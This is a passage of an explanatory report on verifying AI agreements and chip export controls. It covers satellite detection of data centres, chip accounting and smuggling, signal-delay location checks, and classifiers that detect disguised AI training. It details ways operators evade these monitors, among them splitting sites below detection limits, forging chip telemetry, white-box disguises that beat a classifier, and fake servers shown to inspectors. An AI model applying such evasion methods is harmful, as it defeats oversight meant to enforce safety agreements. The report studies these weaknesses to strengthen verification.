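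An outside inspector who reports only whether a state is complying could in principle satisfy both requirements. Coe and Vaynman note that this works only if both sides trust the inspector, and the CIA's use of the inspection teams in Iraq gives other governments a reason for distrust. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* applies their argument to AI agreements and warns that a race for a lasting monopoly may give governments less reason for restraint than mutual nuclear vulnerability did.

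### What secrecy can add

Secret methods catch people who haven't prepared for them. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. Swipe samples showed that it had done so several times. By most accounts, the North Koreans hadn't realised how much a laboratory could learn from traces of dust. If they had, they would probably have cleaned more carefully or told a more plausible story.

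Secrecy can also deter cheating by leaving violators unsure what could catch them. If the earlier violator, with *G* = 1 and *L* = 9, thinks only the methods he knows about are in use, and they would catch him 5% of the time, he will cheat. But if he thinks there is a one-in-four chance of a hidden sensor that would catch him 40% of the time, his chance of escaping everything is 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855. His risk of being caught is then 14.5%, above the 10% he will accept. This suspicion deters him whether or not the sensor exists. A real sensor that he doesn't suspect has no deterrent effect, although it may still catch him.

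A 1962 Pentagon directive in Richelson's collection extended secrecy to all military space programmes, because hiding only some launches would draw attention to them. Other documents record a weaker argument from 1961, when a CIA security official opposed showing the Soviets a CORONA photograph. His only evidence that this would do harm was the great effort the government had already made to keep the programme secret. A few months later, a military representative complained that organisations expected to interpret pictures from a new CORONA camera couldn't prepare because they weren't allowed to know about it.

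Secrecy also makes it harder for anyone to find a method's flaws before the watched party does. Outside seismologists have argued for decades over how well decoupling works, which is one reason the limits of the test-ban network are so well understood. Only the few people cleared to know about a secret sensor can scrutinize it this way, and some of them may have built it.

The hardest problem is deciding whether to reveal what a secret method has found. Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, whom Coe and Vaynman cite, call this the disclosure dilemma. A government that discloses its evidence of cheating may teach the next cheat what to avoid, as the United States seems to have done when it showed India the photograph of Pokhran. If it keeps the evidence secret, other governments have to take its word that cheating occurred.

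The National Academies' panel recommended that the United States keep both national and international monitoring. It judged the American systems better, partly because they can concentrate on particular countries, but it valued the international network's data as a common basis for discussing a suspected test when Washington doesn't want to share its own. In the dispute over Lop Nur, the shared data showed only two tiny tremors, and other governments can make little use of any further evidence American intelligence has if they aren't allowed to see it.

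## Can large AI computing sites and chips be tracked if their owners know how?

The owner of a large AI data centre would struggle to hide its heat, just as a government can't stop a nuclear explosion from shaking the ground. The biggest AI data centres can use as much electricity as a city, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. The equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it.

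Outsiders can find the largest sites even if the owners know what outsiders look for. They may well miss a small site, or a medium-sized one that the owner has hidden. Some researchers would prefer to track the chips from the factory onwards, but smugglers have taken hundreds of thousands of them to China despite American export controls.

Export controls are one reason governments want to know where AI computing happens. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run AI models. Governments may also agree one day to limit AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that states may refuse to restrain themselves unless they can check that their rivals are doing the same. One of its examples is a rule that, before releasing a new model widely, developers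 must test whether it makes weapons of mass destruction easier to get. A government could evade such a rule by training the model at a secret site.

### Heat, power and paperwork

The research group Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centres. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) explains that the group's staff combine satellite pictures with building permits and company statements. They count and measure the cooling units on and around each building, estimate how much heat the units can remove, and use that to work out the site's power. From the power and the likely type of chip, they estimate computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip, which takes very roughly a kilowatt to run.

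According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, a data center's true cooling capacity can be twice or half what Epoch AI's model estimates, because a photograph doesn't show how fast the fans turn. Permits and utility records narrow the range.

In November 2025 Epoch AI's database covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. It now lists 96 sites, which can supply their computers with 15.1 gigawatts in total. The largest, in New Carlisle, Indiana, accounts for just over one gigawatt.

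*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, tested satellite pictures on two sites. The first was a data centre under construction in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 its owner announced that the steel structures were complete, but a picture from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. The steel seemed to be nearing completion only in August.

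The second was Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, built by Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI's cooling model put its power at 200 to 500 megawatts, and the published figure was 300. Aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines there in April 2025, although xAI had been offered permits for only 15. After local people complained, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite picture from October showed 12.

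FAS concluded that satellite pictures work well for following construction at a known site but poorly for finding an unknown one. A finished data centre can look like a warehouse, and a substation beside it may belong to the factory next door. During construction, the open foundations may show where the rows of computers will go. FAS also expects heat-sensing satellites to help. One launched in March 2026 can distinguish details about 3.5 metres across.

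Epoch AI and FAS have mostly studied sites that somebody had already announced or reported. An owner who knows their methods can say nothing to the press and put another company's name on the permit, but would find it much harder to run the site without cooling.

### How small a site can satellites find?

In *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026), Koopmanschap and Barten asked how small a computing site can be before detection fails. They compared sites of different sizes with ordinary buildings. They divide enforcement of an AI treaty into three tasks: supervising the chips at known sites, making sure new chips go only to those sites, and finding hidden chips. They think the last task will fail first as the amount of computing that worries governments shrinks.

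| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large water-cooled plant with cooling towers | Very unusual on a building this small |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Small air-conditioning units | Similar units serve 43% of American commercial buildings |

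A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A row of cooling towers beside a small building therefore stands out. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites above 10 megawatts are mostly detectable if nobody has tried to hide them.

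They warn that this threshold rests on a single analysis, which used a program Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite pictures. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, the largest of which was 3.2 megawatts. It is therefore unclear how well it would detect sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Intelligence agencies, with sharper pictures and other sources, may be able to find smaller sites.

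Anyone searching a whole country also has to deal with false alarms. Suppose a program checks a million buildings, five of which are hidden sites, and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. Even if it finds all five, analysts have to pick them out of about 1,005 candidates.

Electricity records could shorten the list of possible sites, since a data centre draws almost the same power day and night. But so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, and there are somewhere between 335 and 1,325 ordinary data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. Getting the records requires the local utility's cooperation, and an owner can avoid appearing in them by generating power on site. Intercepting communications would add little, because most of the traffic in a training run never leaves the building. Vibration sensors could help confirm a suspected underground site, but only if someone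 can place them nearby.

Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can't rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They stress that this range is very uncertain because researchers have hardly studied concealment.

How much a hidden site of that size matters depends on what a treaty forbids. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations in three days, 10²⁵ in about a month and 10²⁷ in eight years. With 100,000 chips, 10²⁷ would take about nine and a half months. A hidden site with 10,000 chips could therefore easily break the strictest of these limits but not, in practice, the loosest.

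### Counting the world's chips

The number of unaccounted-for AI chips limits how big a hidden data centre can be. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's accounts, in which 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips can be traced to particular companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of these too, which would leave around a million as their rough upper bound on the largest hidden site.

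The bound depends on accurate bookkeeping. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected a mistake that had inflated its "other" category by about 1 million H100-equivalents, which is as large as the bound itself. The correction was about 5% of the total, which suggests that the 20.2 million figure is also in H100-equivalents, not individual chips.

Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. A government could order a company to move some of its chips to a secret site without changing the ownership totals. Detecting the move would require comparing the company's purchases with the capacity of its known buildings, and a twofold error in the cooling estimates could easily hide the difference.

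### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think a treaty should concentrate on chips, mainly because developers may not need one big site. If they can train a model across several places at once, a government could spread 100,000 chips over 20 sites of 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Clymer's program worked reliably only above 10 megawatts. Splitting up the work might add 30% to the cost, but Scher and Thiergart think a government set on breaking a treaty would pay that.

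They also argue that chips are closer than data centres to what a treaty would regulate. In 2024 more than 80% of the electricity used by data centres went to work other than AI, and some of them hold secret government networks. Inspecting every data centre would cause arguments over buildings that contain no AI chips.

Finally, few companies can make the chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory those processors need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print the chips. Inspectors could register each chip as it leaves the factory. In the worst case, governments could stop production.

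Scher and Thiergart would still monitor the construction of data centres. Tracking new chips doesn't locate the millions already sold, so a treaty would have to start with governments declaring the chips they have. Other governments would need a way to check those declarations.

The number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability is also falling. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better training methods cut the computing needed about threefold each year. By that estimate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 could be matched with about 1,000 two years later. Unless detection improves just as fast, a growing share of the sites that can train such models will be too small to see from orbit.

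### How sellers and smugglers responded to export rules

American export controls have already tested how well governments can track chips. The rules and their exact dates are public.

Nvidia adapted to American export controls within weeks. In late August 2022 the American government told the company that it needed a licence to sell its best chips to China, and on 7 October the government published the general rule. By early November Nvidia was offering the A800, a version with slower connections between chips that fell just outside the rule. A similar version of the H100, the H800, followed in March 2023. On 17 October 2023 the government tightened the rule to cover both. Nvidia was taking orders for another weakened chip, the H20, by early February 2024. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* estimates that about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally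 in 2024, mostly H800s and H20s.

This was legal. Nvidia had an advantage that most watched parties lack, because the rule specified exactly what it could sell. It also already had a strong chip and only needed to weaken it.

Smugglers seem to have taken three to five months to respond to the October 2023 rule. Allen told the House science committee in *Written Testimony* that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before that month. Industry sources told him that large operations were under way by early 2024. The timing makes sense, because Chinese companies could buy the H800 legally until the rule changed. But demand for AI chips was growing rapidly everywhere in 2023, and unreported smuggling may have started earlier.

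Smugglers then adapted to inspections. Allen cites a December 2024 investigation by *The Information*, which found that when smugglers heard an inspection was coming, they copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines. In 2026 American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of a similar scheme. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that the men allegedly set up non-working replicas for the inspectors to count and that one of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Advance notice helped the smugglers, just as knowing a satellite's timetable helped the crews at Pokhran.

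American officials also hid tracking devices in some AI chip shipments they thought likely to end up in China, according to an August 2025 Reuters report described in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). People who sold restricted chips in China told Reuters that they already searched shipments for trackers, so at least some smugglers had adapted before the story came out.

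Some smuggling may involve company insiders. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over the illegal sale of 130 advanced servers to Chinese customers. The prosecutors described a senior Nvidia manager as the central figure, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).

Estimates of the total number of smuggled chips vary widely because outsiders know only about detected smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity. Court cases and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, earlier estimated between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone, with a median of 140,000.

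Customs records can also help reveal smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smugglers have to deceive Malaysian officials but have much less reason to lie to Chinese officials, because China doesn't enforce US export controls. Now that the comparison is public, China could prevent future ones by publishing less detailed figures.

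The rules have also changed direction. The United States decided to allow sales to China of the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20 (Tang and Tran, 2026, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*). But about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government hadn't approved large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report cited in *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026). Judging export controls by smuggling figures requires allowing for such changes, because smugglers lose customers when buyers can get a similar chip legally.

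### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

A chip can help prove where it is. A computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with a cryptographic key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the chip can be at most 150 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip.

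If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply within 5 milliseconds of contacting it, the chip must be within 750 kilometres. It can't be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, because that round trip takes at least 17 milliseconds. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that an inspector with several servers can draw a circle around each and locate the chip in the area where the circles overlap. An early proposal from IAPS, *Location Verification for AI Chips* by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, notes that this method is much less precise than satellite navigation but harder to fake.

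The owner can be allowed to know how this works, because delaying the answer only makes the chip look farther away and doesn't help to prove that it is where it should be. But the chip's private key has to stay secret. Scher and Thiergart call protecting it the main security problem, because anyone who extracted it could have another computer answer in the chip's place. This is Kerckhoffs's principle applied to hardware, except that the owner has the chip in his own building and can spend years trying to extract the key. They think chips probably need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on the method.

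The landmark servers must also be secure, since someone who controlled one could falsify its measurements. Inspectors also have to allow for ordinary internet delays, because signals travel about a third slower in optical fibre than in empty space and cables seldom run straight. If an inspector in Singapore allows 30 milliseconds to avoid false alarms, a chip in Hong Kong with an unusually direct connection could pass. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend placing many servers close to where smuggling is most likely, which would allow stricter time limits. They estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year.

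The method works only when a chip is switched on and connected, so it can't follow a shipment, and a smuggled chip may never respond. A failure to respond therefore has to count as a warning, although it can also mean that the chip has broken. In one group of 1,056 Nvidia chips, operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a company with 10,000 chips should lose about 45 a year, so if 1,000 stop responding, someone should visit the site.

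Avellar and Grunewald also suggest choosing chips at random by serial number and asking owners to send them in within a day or two. If an owner has sold a tenth of his chips and inspectors ask for 20, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. This works even if the owner knows the procedure. But he might send a different chip with a copied serial number, so inspectors would need to examine each one carefully.

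Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, says in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that mail-in inspections aren't secure enough. Of the methods he and his colleagues reviewed, only physical inspections and signal delay met all their criteria. In the more than 10 million scenarios they simulated, physical inspections never found more smuggled chips per dollar than signal delay. They would still use inspections to follow up suspicious results.

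### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to fit advanced chips with a way to check their location. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, carried a report that the bill would be included in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. Negotiations were continuing in mid-November, with a final text expected in December, so the requirement is not yet law.

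The bill's options include inspections and statements from the companies, as well as signal delay. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's version calls for "periodic" inspections, which need not be random. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is a good one, given what smugglers did when they knew an inspection was coming. The government would also have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement.

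The chip industry opposes the bill's tracking requirements. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia told him privately that chip tracking is feasible but never put anything in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from *MIT Technology Review*, to which Nvidia did not respond.

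Nvidia's work supports Foster on the basic technology. According to Avellar and Grunewald, someone has already built a simple version for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing a location check that measures delays to its own servers. The company planned to offer it first on Blackwell, the generation of chips after the H100's. But customers choose whether to install Nvidia's monitoring software. An honest company might install it to find its own missing machines, but smugglers would not, so it could catch them only if the law or a condition of sale made it compulsory.

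Even a perfect location check wouldn't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that may be serving an American company or a middleman with ties to China. A Chinese company can also rent computing power abroad without importing anything.

### Several layers of monitoring

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that people will get around any single point of control. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers for checking a treaty, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own:

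- security features built into AI chips
- devices that copy the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

Baker and colleagues treat satellite pictures only as a supplement. The first three layers mostly concern what known chips are doing, and they expect owners to be able to get around these layers until engineers have done much more work. Whistleblowers, interviews and spies are available now, but nobody knows how well they would work.

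How much extra detection layers help depends on whether they miss the same sites. Suppose three layers each miss half of all hidden sites. If they fail independently, all three will miss only one site in eight. But if they all miss the same half, for example because those sites are small, three layers are no better than one. This is a real danger because a small site needs less cooling, fewer chips and fewer staff who might talk.

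A whistleblower can report a site that satellite images would not reveal. Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025) describes a bill to reward people who report violations of American export controls. The Senate passed the bill on 20 May 2026, and it then went to the House. An owner who knows about such a reward can hire fewer people and choose them for loyalty, but this is harder when there are 100,000 chips to install than when there are 1,000.

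## Can AI training be recognised when the operator knows how the monitor works?

Finding a data centre or tracking its chips doesn't show what the chips are doing. The same Nvidia H100 can train a new AI model or answer customers' questions with an existing one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes an agreement under which declared chips could run existing models but not carry out large-scale training. To enforce this, inspectors have to tell the two activities apart, while the operator may be trying to make them look the same.

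A workload classifier is a program that infers from signals such as power draw whether a chip is training a model, running one or doing something else. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) reported that these classifiers had recognised undisguised training with 95% accuracy, but that nobody had systematically tested them against evasion. Three studies have since run such tests, and their classifiers caught most disguised training. Detection was much worse in the only study that let the evader examine the classifier first.

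### What training does to a chip

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. During inference, the weights stay fixed while data goes through the model in a forward pass to produce an answer. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change to reduce the model's errors, and an optimiser update, which makes those changes.

The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a page of text takes about three times as much computation and energy as reading it. Training also usually needs more memory, because the chip has to keep intermediate results for the backward pass. During the weight update, the chip mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so its power draw briefly falls. An operator can spread these traces out or hide them among other work, but can't remove them entirely while still training.

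Total energy use is not enough to identify training, because an inspector doesn't know how much text the chip is processing. Inference on three million words uses about as much energy as training on one million. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) also tested how much arithmetic a chip does per byte fetched from memory, but 101 of 286 set-ups that weren't training fell within the range typical of training. A classifier therefore has to use how the signals change over time.

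### Five rounds of disguise and retraining

Once a second, Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already report to software, including power draw, temperature and memory use. The readings don't include the model's weights or training data, which makes them easier for a company with secrets to accept. The study covered 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Of these, 867 were training runs, and 421 of the training runs were disguised.

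The classifier was 98.2% accurate across the whole collection. It missed about 1% of training and wrongly flagged about 3% of other work. When Rahman and Tajdari left out one chip model at a time and tested the classifier on it, accuracy on undisguised work stayed above 99%.

Then, in each of five rounds, they devised new disguises to exploit the classifier's weaknesses and retrained it on examples of those disguises. The table's last column shows how well the retrained classifier detected a family of disguises that they had left out of its training.

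| Round | General class of disguise | Detection by the previous classifier | Detection after retraining, disguise left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how heavily the chip works | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Passing training off as inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | Combining several disguises | 83–100% | 98–100% |
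| 4, several chips | Disguising training across chips | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | White-box | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The classifier detected a disguise every time once it had trained on examples of it. It averaged 95.2% against families of disguises it hadn't seen, or 92.2% with the white-box disguises included.

In a white-box test, the evader knows the monitor's inner workings. The most successful white-box disguise escaped the round-four classifier 94% of the time. After retraining, the classifier caught 87% of white-box disguises that hid full training, but only 43% of those that hid a lighter form of training, which adjusts a small number of added weights.

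The range of 43% to 87% probably overstates how well the classifier would do against an operator who knew it in detail. The evaders had studied the round-four classifier and designed their disguises to beat it. Rahman and Tajdari then tested the retrained classifier on the same disguises, without letting the evaders study it. An operator who had the current version would be in the same position as the evaders who escaped up to 94% of the time. Rahman and Tajdari call for more white-box rounds to find out whether an evader with this access can always win.

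Retraining the classifier also requires examples of the disguises. In the experiment, the defender received every disguise, correctly labelled. An operator would not give inspectors a sample of a disguise that worked, so the inspectors might never learn that the classifier needed retraining.

Rahman and Tajdari describe the white-box round as a "disaster scenario for governance", comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. Under a treaty, such access would be closer to normal, because few governments would let a rival's monitoring program into their data centres without examining it first. Inspectors should plan for such access anyway, following Kerckhoffs's principle.

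### Readings the operator can forge

All these results assume that the readings are true. The readings reach the inspector through software on the operator's own computers, so the operator could invent them or replay old ones from permitted work. A better classifier wouldn't help, because it would be analysing the wrong data.

Rahman and Tajdari say the chips would need three protections:

- The monitor has to take its readings from a part of the chip that the operator can't alter.
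- The chip has to sign the readings with a cryptographic key, together with a fresh random number so that nobody can reuse an old recording.
- A check at start-up has to confirm that nobody has replaced the monitoring program with a more lenient one.

Current chips don't keep records that are secure against tampering by the operator. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji et al., 2026) points out that even the H100 has no sealed log, and that whoever controls the computer around it can reset or forge its counters. Some processors have protected areas meant to keep out even the computer's owner, but researchers have repeatedly broken into them. Nvidia says its version isn't designed to stop advanced physical attacks.

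Better hardware could take most of a decade. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop chips that can reliably meter their own computing, plus another four years before enough of them are in use. Ansari also argues that the hardware needn't be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can detect tampering afterwards, as they can with the metal seals in nuclear plants.

A second sensor can expose some disguises even if the graphics chip's readings are not forged. Rahman and Tajdari put an ordinary smart plug on one desktop computer and compared its power readings with the graphics chip's. During undisguised AI and scientific work, the rest of the computer used about 68 to 80 watts. Some disguises raised this to 180 to 230 watts by keeping the main processor busy, which the graphics chip's readings didn't show. Rahman has since planned a follow-up, described on the funding site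 Manifund, that would use dedicated hardware sensors because the chip's readings could be forged.

### The inspector's own probe

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and measured the current's magnetic field instead of using the chip's readings. An inspector could own such a probe, and the operator couldn't change its readings through software.

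The probe took about ten million measurements a second, fast enough to pick up the optimiser update, which is often too short to show in readings taken once a second. Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 honest five-second recordings, covering 17 publicly available AI models and 25 kinds of other computing. Their classifier told training, inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy, even on AI models it hadn't seen. Accuracy stayed above 90% when they cut the measurement rate 256-fold, so slower and presumably cheaper equipment might be enough.

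They also made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference, using four kinds of disguise. They trained the classifier on three kinds at a time and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the four disguises. Under the remaining one, which hid the lighter form of training among inference, it caught 48% to 88%. Adding a rule that checked for the optimiser update raised this to at least 98%.

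Gargiulo and Kulp wrote the extra rule after seeing which disguise was getting through, so the 98% shows how well a monitor can do once its designers know what to look for, and doesn't predict how it would do against a new disguise. They set the rule to add no false alarms on their honest recordings, but it added some on recordings they had held back. They also didn't adjust the disguises to beat the classifier, so the 48% to 88% doesn't show that the probe is better than Rahman and Tajdari's method at stopping a white-box evader.

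During inference in these recordings, the models only read prompts and never generated text. Generating text is much of what a commercial chatbot does, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary chatbot traffic would cause a false alarm.

The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69% in the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the effect, so a training run that would normally take 30 days would take between 42 and 98. Rahman and Tajdari think slowdowns of this kind make hidden training uneconomic for the largest models. That is probably true for a company, but a government that badly wanted the model might accept the delay. If better methods keep cutting the computing needed for training about threefold a year, the disguise that slows training most would set an operator back by only about a year.

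Using the probe requires physical access to the chips, and probably inspectors on site at all times. They would have to make sure that nobody moved or replaced it. Fitting probes throughout a rival's data centre would take far more legal and practical work than collecting readings the chips already produce.

### Learning what permitted work looks like

The classifiers above learn from examples of training, including disguised training, so their designers have to anticipate what an evader might do. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead has the operator declare what a chip will be doing. The inspector records the chip's current during that work, and the monitor then flags anything that looks different from the recording.

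Kimpson tested this on one H200 with a similar probe and 23.4 hours of recordings. The monitor had no examples of training, but across five kinds of disguise it flagged at least 99.9% of the segments that contained disguised training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

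An operator who knows how the monitor works should find it harder to evade a check against the job they declared than an ordinary classifier, because they have to make training look like that particular job, not just unlike training. But Kimpson didn't test the check against an operator who adjusted the disguise to beat it.

The method also depends on the first recording, which inspectors have to make on the operator's own chips. When Kimpson left idle time out of it, the monitor raised an alarm during 99.97% of the chip's idle time, which an inspector would notice straight away. But when the recording included some training, the monitor could later miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. Inspectors can check for this by running known training to see whether the monitor flags it, but in Kimpson's tests this check missed some corrupted recordings.

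A company that often changes its models might need new recordings each time, and each recording would give it another chance to corrupt the monitor. Kimpson's declared work was one small model reading prompts, generating text or idling. A commercial data centre would declare many more kinds of work.

### Testing a machine nobody trusts

Monfared and colleagues looked for evidence that an inspector could use without trusting the chip or the computer around it. In their main method, the inspector sends the chip a mathematical puzzle and times the answer. If the chip is busy with something else, the answer takes longer. In their tests, larger language models running on the same chip caused longer delays.

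Another test checked whether a chip's memory was free. It filled 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data, then sent the chip questions that it could answer quickly only if the data was still there. When the data was in the computer's main memory instead, the answer took more than 350 milliseconds longer. In practice the questions would come at random times, so even an operator who knew exactly how the test worked would have to keep the data in place.

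These tests can show that a chip is busy, but not that it is training. Monfared and colleagues ran them only alongside inference and didn't measure how often they would be wrong. The puzzles slow legitimate work, and the memory test takes up most of the memory a large model would need. The tests are probably best suited to chips that a treaty requires to stay idle.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a group of AI chips, without relying on a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors would then have raw evidence of what the chips had done, but would still have to decide whether the work was allowed.

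### An operator who can't afford to be caught

In ordinary computer security, the defender has to stop every attack, while the attacker needs to succeed only once. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Rahman also works, argues that a treaty reverses this. An operator who has agreed to monitoring, and would lose everything if caught cheating, has to get past every check for as long as the cheating goes on, and the inspectors need to catch it only once. The post is about hidden communication in and out of a data centre, but the argument also applies to hidden training.

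The argument also implies that slow disguises are riskier. If the monitors have a 2% chance each day of exposing hidden training, the chance of exposure over 30 days is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. If the disguise stretches the work to 98 days, as the slowest one in Gargiulo and Kulp's study would, the chance rises to about 86%.

That calculation treats each day as an independent chance of detection, but a disguise that fools a classifier on Monday will probably fool it on Tuesday, and an operator with a copy of the classifier can test disguises in advance. Inspectors would do better to combine the classifier with different checks, such as wall-power meters and unannounced visits. MIRI also suggests telling the operator a sensor's minimum sensitivity, but not how much more sensitive it might be. The operator then can't be sure that a disguise that passed its own tests will fool the sensor.

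The odds of catching secret training also depend on whether an alarm alone counts as catching it. Suppose 100 of 10,000 monitored chips are secretly being used for training. With Rahman and Tajdari's overall error rates, a classifier would flag about 99 of them, along with about 303 chips doing permitted work. About three quarters of the flagged chips would be doing permitted work, so one alarm couldn't justify a severe penalty. Inspectors could wait for several alarms in a row, but that wouldn't clear a permitted job that looked like training the whole time, so they would need the right to examine the chip on site.

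### From eight chips to a whole data centre

Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips in one machine, and the two probe studies used one chip each, while the largest AI developers train models on tens of thousands. Rahman and Tajdari expect training at that scale to be easier to recognise, because chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging results, which produces distinctive traffic. Their results with several chips support this, but the four disguises they tested on several chips all came from round four, before the evaders could see inside the classifier. It is still unknown how well a white-box disguise would work across many chips.

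The three studies used only Nvidia chips. Google and Amazon use chips of their own design, and a treaty that included China would have to cover Huawei's. The disguises in Rahman and Tajdari's study also used only standard AI software, but a government could pay specialists to write something more sophisticated.

New training methods may be a bigger problem. Ansari warns that the signals from training and inference may become more alike. In reinforcement learning, now a standard part of building advanced models, a model spends much of its time generating answers and updates its weights in between. On a power trace this might look like training hidden among inference, which was the hardest case for both Rahman and Tajdari's classifier and Gargiulo and Kulp's. None of the three studies reports testing reinforcement learning.

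Even a perfect training detector would not show what a permitted model was being used for. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out that an existing model might be able to do research that an agreement forbids. Inference needs relatively few chips, so inspectors could rule this out with high confidence only if they monitored almost every relevant group of chips, including any the operator hadn't declared.
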